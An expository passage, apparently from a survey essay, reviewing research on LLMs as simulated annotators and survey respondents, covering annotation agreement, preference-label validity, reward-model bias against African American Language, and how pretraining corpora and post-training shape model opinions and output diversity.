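### Political texts and a codebook

The most favourable evidence comes from tasks with written rules. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-coding tasks from 14 published political science studies. In one task, coders decide whether a passage from a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security threat. The three researchers prepared a codebook for each study, with definitions, rules and often examples. Each of them then used it to code 100 texts, without discussing the difficult ones. Thirteen models followed the same codebooks.

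The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}},$$

where the denominator is the disagreement that chance would produce, given how common each label is. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction matters when one label is rare. In four of the studies the coders agreed on more than 85% of texts, but alpha was below 0.45 because nearly all the labels were "no".

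In the seven studies where the human coders agreed best, their average alpha with each other was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the human coders. In the other seven studies, the human coders' average alpha with each other was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 online workers, each of whom coded 20 texts from one study. Half of the texts were those the models agreed on most, and half were those they agreed on least. On these texts, the models had an average alpha of 0.329 with the three coders, compared with 0.199 for the workers, and they were closer to the coders than the workers were in 11 of the 14 studies. Both alphas are low partly because so many of the selected texts are contested.

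These figures measure agreement with the three Harvard doctoral students who wrote the paper, not with the coders of the original studies. Three of the studies had original labels for the same concept, and those labels differed from the students' about as much as the students' differed from each other, so the students' labels aren't obviously unusual. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped to draft the codebooks, which might have made them easier for models to follow. But the main results held when the researchers used the original codebooks from three additional studies.

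The models and the students might also share an academic way of reading that the wider public doesn't have. Workers with more education agreed with the students slightly more, but this relationship disappeared when Nakamura and colleagues controlled for which task each worker had done. With about a dozen workers per task, they could have missed a small effect.

### Finding contested texts

The models also disagreed in the right places. The researchers measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity,

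$$G = 2p(1-p),$$

where *p* is the share of models that answer "yes". It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the studies with better human agreement, the average was 0.075 for texts on which the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they split. The second figure is about what results when two of the 13 models dissent. Specialists had trouble with the same texts. In two of the studies, experts on the subject agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed most.

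This is a clear improvement on random flips, which spread disagreement over both easy and hard texts. But predicting which texts people will disagree about is easier than reproducing how each person judges them. In the example of the ten posts, a group of models whose labels differed on the jokes would pass this test even if no single model matched Dev and Eli in objecting to all four.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports that models were less certain about questions on which three human annotators agreed less. When most of the models differed from a human, they had usually answered "uncertain" rather than taken the opposite view. By contrast, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models did not capture uncertainty about emotions, and cites a study by Ni and colleagues (2026) in which models generally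 predicted human disagreement poorly across several tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that disagreement over a legal or political text often comes from ambiguous wording, which is in the model's input, while disagreement over an emotion may depend more on the reader, about whom the model has no information.

### Why matters of taste are different

A codebook defines what counts as a correct answer, and researchers can improve it when annotators disagree. Nakamura and colleagues revised theirs for a study of American foreign-policy documents, in which coders had to decide whether a text was mainly about an adversary's domestic politics. With clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, agreement among the three humans, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the humans reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the smaller models did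 worse with the longer instructions.

When the task is to choose the funnier of two jokes, the researcher wants to measure the annotators' own reactions. Telling everyone to choose the shorter joke could raise agreement, but the labels would then contain no information about what people find funny. A model that follows instructions very well has a large advantage on the first kind of task but little on this kind, where its answers have to come from training or a persona prompt.

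Many real tasks fall between these extremes. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studies evaluative language, which is often indirect. It finds that models don't necessarily solve the difficulties human annotators have, and recommends checking a model's labels case by case when the task is subjective. In the political science studies, the task closest to a personal reaction was probably the one on emotive rhetoric in parliament. Coders could disagree, for instance, about whether routine thanks and praise should count. Alpha among the three human coders was −0.02, slightly worse than chance, so comparing a model's labels with theirs would tell us little.

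### Do human labels record preferences?

AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers often disagreed with each other. Some of that disagreement probably reflects different tastes, but some of it may reflect no taste at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who train models on human preferences should first check whether the labels are preferences. They distinguish four things that a label can record:

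- **A non-attitude.** The annotator has no opinion and answers because the task requires an answer, for example when rating a routine greeting.
- **A constructed preference.** The annotator forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. People judge a treatment differently, for instance, if they read that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die.
- **A measurement artefact.** The label comes from the way the researcher asked. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their labels answer different questions.
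- **A genuine preference.** The annotator gives much the same answer at different times and under equivalent wordings, and the answer fits with their other attitudes.

They mainly test consistency. In two collections of human ratings, they found that inconsistency systematically skewed the results. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

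Unstable answers can still be useful. Someone who chooses one of two responses in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, and training a model on that preference is defensible. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but object that the same statistics also fit a person who has no opinion or is reacting to the order of the options. They don't claim that all labels are suspect, since people probably have stable preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

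Consistency is also an imperfect test, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass it. If inconsistent annotators are more common in some groups than in others, excluding them changes whom the labels represent, much as a quality filter changes whose writing a corpus contains. Dubois and colleagues had already made a similar selection for AlpacaFarm's human benchmark, testing 34 crowdworkers and keeping the 16 whose choices agreed with the researchers' more than 70% of the time.

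These problems make agreement with human labels hard to interpret. In AlpacaFarm, both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer responses. The simulation may have reproduced a real preference for detail, or an artefact of people using length as a shortcut when they have no strong opinion. The agreement score would be the same in either case. Only the simulated annotators favoured the first response in the prompt and responses from their own underlying model.

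By this argument, random flips imitate a person with a weak opinion or none. A simulated annotator that has a fixed choice but flips it 25% of the time gives the same answer twice in only 62.5% of cases. Dev and Eli would easily pass a consistency test, so simulating them with random flips replaces genuine preferences with something close to non-attitudes.

### Reward models and African American Language

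High average agreement can also hide worse performance on some varieties of a language. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for this. They took a standard set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and removed examples containing computer code, which left 1,843. They then converted a copy of every text into African American Language, using one set of rules for grammar and another for spellings that reflect pronunciation. A reward model is correct if it scores the preferred response higher than the rejected one.

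All 17 models were less accurate on the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 points, and 12 were statistically significant. In one example, a model scored a refusal higher than the answer "1234" when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored "1234" higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the refusal was also translated.

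The researchers also compared the scores for the two versions of each response. Every model scored the White Mainstream English version higher on average, with effect sizes (*d*, roughly the average difference in standard deviations) from 0.44 to 1.03. The gap remained when the prompt itself was in African American Language, so an assistant trained on these scores would learn to answer a speaker of the dialect in mainstream English.

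The result changed when people had written the texts. Mire and colleagues had 2,365 pairs in which the African American Language came from social media and transcribed speech, and human translators wrote the mainstream versions. Six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred African American Language, and two had no significant preference. These texts had no prompts and looked unlike a chatbot's answers, which may have made the scores less meaningful. But the machine translations include odd spellings such as "rememba" and "divusity", and linguistics students who speak the dialect rated an earlier set, made with the spelling rules, about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Some of the models' apparent bias against the dialect may therefore be a response to odd spelling.

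The drop in accuracy is harder to dismiss, because both responses in a pair were translated in the same way. But the measure assumes that people would still prefer the same response after translation, and nobody collected new labels from speakers of African American Language to check. A preference for mainstream replies may also match these speakers' own judgments. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

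### Corpus or preference data?

A reward model usually begins as a language model trained on a filtered corpus, then learns from labelled comparisons. Either stage could make it worse at judging African American Language. Deas and colleagues found that the dialect is rare in web corpora and rarer still after some filters. Mire and colleagues found that it is also rare in preference data. An automatic detector gave the comparisons behind the reward models an average score of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written texts in the dialect. The people who supplied the comparisons could also have disliked the dialect, or simply preferred familiar phrasing.

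*Rejected Dialects* doesn't separate these causes, but its results allow two informal comparisons. Four of the reward models started from the same base model, Llama 3 8B, so they share a pretraining corpus and its filters. Their accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. On the human-written pairs, one of them preferred mainstream English (*d* = 0.25) and another preferred African American Language by about the same amount (*d* = −0.26). That difference must come from later training.

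Two other reward models learned from the same preference data but started from different base models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. Accuracy fell by 2 points for both. Their preferences on the human-written pairs were small and in opposite directions, 0.08 and −0.17. This suggests the base model has some influence too, though the two also differ in size.

Later training can therefore change which variety a reward model prefers. The loss of accuracy in all 17 models could still come from pretraining, since their base models probably all learned from corpora with little African American Language. It could equally come from preference data that contains almost none. Adding comparisons in the dialect to the preference data might fix the second problem but not the first. Mire and colleagues, citing Hofmann and colleagues (2024), warn that racial biases from pretraining can persist even when later training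 has made a model's outward behavior more acceptable.

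## Do a model's opinions follow its training corpus?

Simulated people's opinions can vary as much as real people's and still be biased on average. A corpus filter can cause this bias only if the model's opinions follow those in its pretraining corpus and the filter changed the opinions in that corpus. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on the first condition and very little on the second.

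### Left- and right-leaning documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues counted political documents in the training data of three open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, since revised). They chose models whose corpora don't overlap. OLMo 3 trained mostly on Dolma 3, a broad web corpus, and then briefly on Dolmino 3, which is smaller and more heavily filtered. Falcon 2 trained on RefinedWeb, and Pythia trained on the Pile.

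The researchers excluded code and mathematics, drew 200,000 documents at random from each corpus (500,000 from Dolma 3), and removed those that weren't in English. Two language models then labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" meaning that the document either had no political content or took no side. The researchers did the same with OLMo 3's post-training data.

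| Data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference comparisons | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

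The post-training data contain less political text than the corpora, but the political text they do contain leans much further left. Some of the most common topics in these documents consist of words like "stereotypes", "harmful", "respectful" and "assistant", so part of the lean may come from examples of a chatbot declining to generalise about a group.

Ceron and colleagues describe the Pile and RefinedWeb as the least curated of the four corpora, yet these two have the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. If filtering caused the lean, we would expect them to have the lowest. The ratio is also slightly lower in the filtered Dolmino 3 than in the broader Dolma 3. In the data for the previous model, OLMo 2, the filtered corpus has the higher ratio, at about 3.1 compared with 2.8 in the broad one. These corpora also differ in their sources, so none of the comparisons isolates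 the effect of filtering, but there is no sign of a consistent shift to the left.

The labels contain errors. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, the two models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger than in the table. But 61% of those articles took a side, compared with about 5% of documents in the corpora, where even rare errors on neutral pages add up. If the models wrongly labelled 1% of Dolma 3's neutral pages as left-leaning, those pages would make up a quarter of the corpus's documents labelled left-leaning.

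As a check, Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses to 94 popular American news outlets whose articles people had rated. Among the matched documents with a political label, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the corpus. This is weak confirmation, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) counted as left-leaning. A corpus that took equally from every outlet would have had nearly the same lean.

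### Stances on eight issues

Ceron and colleagues then looked at particular policies. Another language model decided whether each document supported or opposed eight positions, such as stronger environmental protection or stricter limits on immigration. With *S* supporting documents and *O* opposing ones, the stance of a corpus is

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}.$$

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59. On law and order, 705 documents were in favour and 919 against, for a score of −0.13.

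The researchers scored the models on the same scale using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents for at least three days a week. Each model responded 30 times to each of 72 versions of every statement.

Across the eight issues, models' stances correlated with those of their training data at 0.88 on average. The correlation was 0.92 between the base version of OLMo 3 and Dolma 3, and 0.88 between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers. Five of the seven model-corpus pairs in the average involve OLMo 3, so the result depends heavily on one model family. In that family, the base model already leaned in the same direction as the post-trained versions on every issue, though more weakly.

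All the corpora also leaned the same way on all eight issues, and the correlation between pretraining corpora averaged 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation largely preserves a corpus's political orientation but changes the strength of some stances. For example, all four corpora leaned against free-market economic policy, but the strength of that stance in the Pile and RefinedWeb differed from that in the two OLMo corpora by a factor of about two.

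### What a correlation of 0.96 can hide

The stances of two corpora can be highly correlated even if one is substantially further to the right. In the worked example of selection, a filter lowered support for a rent cap by about 7 percentage points. Suppose a filter moved RefinedWeb's documents that far to the right on all eight issues. The correlation between the old and new stances would still be 0.98, which is higher than the average between the real corpora. But on immigration and law and order, the two issues on which documents are most evenly divided, the documents would go from leaning left to leaning right. No two of the real corpora differ in this way, so a uniform shift of this size between them is unlikely. A 7-point shift on the more lopsided issues, however, would not change which way the documents lean and would have little effect on the correlation.

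The similarity of the corpora also makes it hard to show that a model follows its *own* corpus. If two correlations among three variables are known, the third must lie in the range

$$r_{12}\,r_{23} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{12}^2)(1 - r_{23}^2)}.$$

Falcon 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with those in RefinedWeb, and RefinedWeb's correlate at 0.997 with those in the Pile. Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile, which it was not trained on, must therefore be between about 0.83 and 0.92. Almost any large English corpus might have predicted its stances about as well. The estimates are also imprecise because they cover only eight issues, and the 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2's correlation with RefinedWeb runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations don't show that altering the data would change a model's behaviour.

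None of these corpora is an unfiltered crawl, which is the main gap in the evidence on the filter hypothesis. In the raw pool of web text used in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a filter for English leaves 28.2% of the data, and the full recipe for the DCLM corpus leaves 2.1%. If all developers discard much the same 70% at the start, that step could give every corpus the same lean, and comparing the corpora with one another would not reveal it.

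### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a real public, which Ceron and colleagues didn't do. It used an American survey about 32 Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 respondents per case. In one case, the Court ruled that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic. 54% of respondents agreed, including 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

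Eight post-trained models answered each question 30 times, without personas. To measure the opinions in five corpora, the researchers searched for documents that contained keywords from each case. They then had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5. They collected between 57 and 2,005 documents per case from an older version of Dolma.

Two of the models, both versions of OLMo, are known to have trained on exactly this corpus. Their answers correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63, but didn't correlate significantly with those of the public, Democrats or Republicans. GPT-4o's answers were also significantly closer to Dolma and two similar corpora than to those of the people surveyed. But Llama 3 70B resembled Democrats (0.48) about as much as it resembled the closest available stand-in for its corpus (0.53), and BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, didn't significantly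 resemble any of the corpora.

This is better evidence than a comparison on eight broad issues, and it suggests that the opinions of a model without a persona are closer to the text written about an issue than to the public's view of it. But it has the same weakness, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training data, and models from several companies all resembled the same three corpora. Llama 3 70B also rated the documents and was one of the models tested. If its ratings reflect its own leanings, its opinions will appear to match the corpora more closely than they do.

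The corpora differed more here than in the other study. C4 and the Pile were less similar to the remaining three, and Xu and colleagues suggest that different curation may be the reason. Curation could matter more for a particular dispute than for a whole area of policy, because a corpus may contain only a few hundred documents on the dispute. But small samples of documents would also lower the correlations, even if the opinions in the corpora were identical.

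### When does the lean appear?

A filter acts before pretraining, so any lean it causes should already exist in the base model. This was one of the earliest comparisons that researchers made. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with *N* ordered options, their measure of similarity is

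$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

where *W* is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match. If everyone in a group chose the first of four options and the model always chose the second, the similarity would be 0.67.

The table gives the averages for four of OpenAI's models. The first two are base models and the other two are post-trained.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
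|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

The base models were closest to moderates, and these two post-trained models were closest to liberals. Santurkar and colleagues report a similar shift toward the views of educated and wealthy people. This seems to count against filtering as the source of the educated, liberal lean, because the base models were trained on filtered text and didn't have that lean.

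The shift was uneven, however. One of the smaller post-trained models, text-ada-001, was closest to conservatives, and the post-trained model from AI21 Labs was closest to moderates. In the table, the post-trained models are less similar to every group, with the smallest drop for liberals. The newest model had become extreme, giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

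The base models may also match moderates because of the near-even answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. A base model may have learned a political lean in pretraining but be unable to express it by choosing a lettered answer. Post-training would then reveal the lean rather than create it, which would fit the weak but consistent stances of OLMo 3's base version.

More recent studies still disagree about when in training opinions appear. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models from American, French and Chinese developers with their post-trained versions and concluded that post-training introduces geopolitical bias. It also used multiple-choice questions, so the same doubt applies. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that base models are often fairly neutral and post-trained ones are further left on economics and culture,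 but adds that pretraining data already contains political orientations. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias at four stages of OLMo 3's training. Fine-tuning on example answers roughly doubled total bias, and later stages raised it further, but what the paper calls deep bias stayed near its pretrained level.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) measures a model's internal activity, so its results don't depend on an answer format. It uses 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in this activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. It then compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B as they process 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The paper argues that post-training leaves this partisan structure intact. But a model has to be able to recognise a Republican's tweet to continue it, so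 the structure may reflect knowledge of politics more than a political opinion.

Pretraining probably sets the direction of many of a model's stances, and post-training strengthens them and changes some. An assistant's liberal answers are therefore poor evidence about corpus filters, especially when the post-training data lean so much further left than the corpus.

### Experiments that change the text

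Researchers have to change a model's training text to find out whether it causes the model's opinions. The best-known early attempt is by Feng and colleagues (2023), who continued the pretraining of existing models on partisan text. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* notes that training on such data can shift a model's political stances, though Ceron and colleagues describe the shifts in this line of research as slight. Xu and colleagues point out that such experiments reveal little about the first pretraining run, in which a model acquires most of its biases. Feng and colleagues also selected text for its politics, so their experiment does not show whether a quality filter that favors textbook prose would make a corpus partisan.

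Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran a more detailed version of this experiment. They took Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government;
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date;
- a random sample of Chinese web text from an open corpus called CulturaX, without any documents from the first two sets.

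They then gave every version the same kind of English-language post-training and asked it questions about China's leaders and institutions. Almost 80% of the time, the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's. All three sets shifted answers in this direction, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the one trained on ordinary web text still called it an autocratic state.

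This is good evidence that opinions in pretraining text can cause opinions in a model, and that ordinary post-training doesn't necessarily erase them. The effect was weaker in languages that share little of their writing system with Chinese. In English-language simulations, a few thousand documents would presumably have a much smaller effect, because they would make up a far smaller share of the text.

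Waight and colleagues also found long passages of state-coordinated text in 1.64% of CulturaX's Chinese documents. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the text in place. A quality classifier probably wouldn't help much either, since scripted news is fluent, well-edited prose. In this case, a corpus can acquire a political lean from what governments publish, and filtering contributes mainly by failing to remove it.

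### Adding 4chan to the corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to an experiment on filtering, because they varied the text from the start of pretraining. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Most developers would want to filter out such posts, so the model trained without them shows roughly what a successful toxicity filter achieves.

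An automatic system scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. On one standard set of prompts, the base model trained only on C4 scored 41, and the one trained with 10% 4chan data scored 50. After post-training on preferences, the C4 model scored 39 and the 4chan model scored 27. The 4chan posts made the base model more toxic but also helped it form a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which apparently made toxic output easier to suppress.

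A change in the corpus can thus have one effect on a base model and the opposite effect on the assistant built from it. So when a post-trained model simulates people, a skew in its corpus, or even in its base model, doesn't reliably predict a skew in its answers. Li and colleagues also warn that leaving out certain kinds of text could have unintended consequences for role-playing and simulated characters. For example, a model trained without text from 4chan would presumably be bad at imitating the people who post there.

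Li and colleagues measured toxicity and general ability, not opinion. The posts they added came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, so they must have changed the politics of the corpus as well as its tone. But a model's toxicity is not direct evidence of its opinions, because a model can be abusive or polite in support of any party.

To test the filter hypothesis, researchers would need to train two models on the same crawl, one with a quality filter and one without, give both the same post-training, and ask them the same survey questions. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares filtered data with the raw pool, but to test whether models can learn anything useful from "low-quality" text. The computing required doesn't fully explain the gap, since each of Li and colleagues' models finished training within 12 hours on 16 processors.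 The difficulty may be that models this small are bad at answering surveys. Even Pythia, with 12 billion parameters, gave enough invalid answers to make its correlation with the Pile too uncertain to interpret.

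## Does the sameness come from the corpus or from later training?

A base model and its post-trained version share a corpus filter, so the filter alone can't explain a difference between them. If both make the same mistake, the filter might explain it, but so might anything else they share, such as the absence from the corpus of people who never publish anything.

Researchers usually have to prompt the two models differently, however, so some of the difference between them may come from the prompts.

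### Emulation and estimation

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three such pairs: Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. They used 59 four-option questions about economic issues from a September 2019 Pew survey. Each model answered first without a description, and then as a Democrat, a Republican, a very liberal person, a very conservative person, a high-income person and a Protestant.

The models had two tasks. In *emulation*, a model answers as one person at a time, and the researchers count the answers. In *estimation*, it states directly what percentage of a group would choose each option. The study measures error on both tasks with the total variation distance,

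$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |h_i - m_i|,$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* and *m<sub>i</sub>* are the shares of humans and of simulated people who choose option *i*. Suppose the humans split 10%, 40%, 35% and 15% over four options. If every simulated person chooses the second option, the distance is 0.60. If the simulated people split evenly, it is only 0.25, although an even split requires no knowledge of anybody's opinions.

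| | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base model was better at emulation in every pair and every condition. The post-trained models' replies to a question overlapped 8 to 14 times as much in two-word sequences as the base models' did, even though the researchers had raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. Post-trained models were usually better at estimation, except in the 7B pair, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 0.142. The models may partly have been recalling the survey results when they estimated, because Pew released the data in 2020 and their training text runs to 2024 or 2025.

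The base models are not faithful either. They beat an even split across the answer options, which scores 0.271 on the same questions, in only 11 of 21 comparisons, and the largest base model did slightly worse than an even split on average. They do better on a measure that counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move to match the human answers. Their errors on it were 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.58 for an even split and 0.57 to 0.70 for the post-trained models. The base models put their answers in roughly the right part of the scale, but often on the wrong option.

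Averaged over all 15 pairs of groups, the base models understated the gaps between groups, at about 70% of the human size, while the post-trained models exaggerated them, at about twice the human size. The base models also ranked the pairs by distance more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

The 70% may overstate how well the base models did. Each group had roughly 80 usable replies per question, and two samples of that size from identical groups would typically differ by about 0.1 by chance. If the researchers measured the gaps question by question, as their definitions suggest, some of the base models' gaps are noise, and the real ones are smaller. Noise can't explain the doubling in post-trained models, because their replies varied much less.

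Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model has learned to be one character, the assistant, and that when it plays a Democrat it produces an assistant's idea of a Democrat. They also mention a simpler explanation, that post-training makes a model's output less random. Less randomness would explain the repetition, and it could also exaggerate differences between groups. If 55% of one group and 45% of another favour a policy, a model that always gives each group's majority answer puts them 100 points apart.

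### Mistakes that both versions make

All six models had larger errors when emulating Republicans than Democrats, by 0.02 to 0.04. Their errors were also larger for very conservative people than for very liberal ones, though the difference was tiny for the base models. Vague answers can't be the reason, because an even split is closer to Republicans' real answers (0.250) than to Democrats' (0.325).

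A corpus could cause this kind of shared mistake, but the mistake doesn't point to a filter in particular. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they examined, with the strongest lean in the least curated ones. Republicans may also have changed their minds about the economy since 2019, in which case newer training text would make a model worse at predicting the old survey.

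Base models are also especially prone to giving unusable answers. The researchers could match only 79% to 87% of their replies to an answer option, and dropped the rest. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* had models and people rate descriptions of invented job applicants, tenants and workers. There too, base models gave many more invalid answers than post-trained ones. Some departed from the requested format, and some listed several options. Fewer than 1% of the human participants' answers were invalid.

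Dropping a fifth of the replies can shift a distribution by at most 0.2, and only if all the dropped replies would have gone to options absent from the remaining replies. The base models' advantage in emulation was between 0.12 and 0.20, so missing replies are unlikely to account for most of it, but they could easily change whether a base model beats an even split.

### Questions that divide people

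Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers, which range from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes. Their score compares a model's error with that of an even split:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{human}, \text{model})}{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{human}, \text{even split})}\right).$$

A perfect simulation scores 100, and one no better than assuming an even split scores 0. The denominator is an average over each collection, because a single question might divide people exactly evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, and ten models scored below 0.

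The collection included 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, using normalised entropy (Shannon entropy divided by its maximum), which is 0 if everybody agrees and 1 if people split evenly. On questions where people nearly agreed, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942, and disappeared at an entropy of around 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76% to 24%. On more divided questions, the base models were better.

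Their explanation is that pretraining and later training penalise different things. In pretraining, a model is penalised heavily for giving a low probability to something that people do write, so it has to cover the whole range. Later training with rewards penalises it for producing answers that score badly, but not for leaving out answers that would have scored well, so it can settle on one good answer without penalty. A statistical decomposition gave a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points from less varied output.

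However, a base model may do well on divided questions even if it has learned nothing about them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models tend to give near-even answers whatever the question, and such answers are accurate only when people are divided. Post-training would then look harmful because it replaced near-even answers that happened to be accurate with more definite ones.

The comparison also mixes the two tasks. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities for each answer letter but asked the post-trained models to estimate percentages, because that method worked best for those models. The post-trained models still did worse on divided questions, so their difficulty with disagreement isn't limited to answering as one person at a time.

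On questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and how funny jokes are, the top five models' predictions were often less accurate than simply splitting responses evenly across the answer options. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be harmless discourages unpopular answers. A corpus filter that removed conspiracy sites could have a similar effect, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

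Later training doesn't always narrow a model. Hu and colleagues also tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. It scored better than the base model and kept the base model's ability to match divided opinion. The ordinary post-trained version had a higher overall score (16.6 compared with 8.5), mostly because it did better on questions where people largely agreed.

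### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Developers rarely release models from the intermediate stages of post-training, but the makers of Olmo 3 did. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7B model, all with the same pretraining. They gave each version prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested moral questions, and collected 16 answers per prompt. They measured variety mainly by the average distance in meaning between those answers, calculated as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

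The versions followed three routes:

- **Think** learned from 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then from preferences, then from rewards for correct answers.
- **Instruct** started from the first stage of Think, learned from 2.2 million further examples with more varied sources, and then went through the same two later stages.
- **RL-Zero** skipped the examples and the preferences and learned only from rewards.

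The table shows how much each stage changed variety, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Route | Example answers | Preferences | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

All of these models have the same corpus and the same filters behind them, so filtering can't account for the loss of about two thirds of the variety. The training method doesn't account for all of it either. Think and Instruct used the same methods on different data and lost variety at different stages. Instruct even recovered some of what Think had lost, probably because its examples came from more sources. But the two finished at nearly the same level, so the data seem to affect when variety disappears more than how much is left. ("Data" here means the post-training examples, not the pretraining corpus.)

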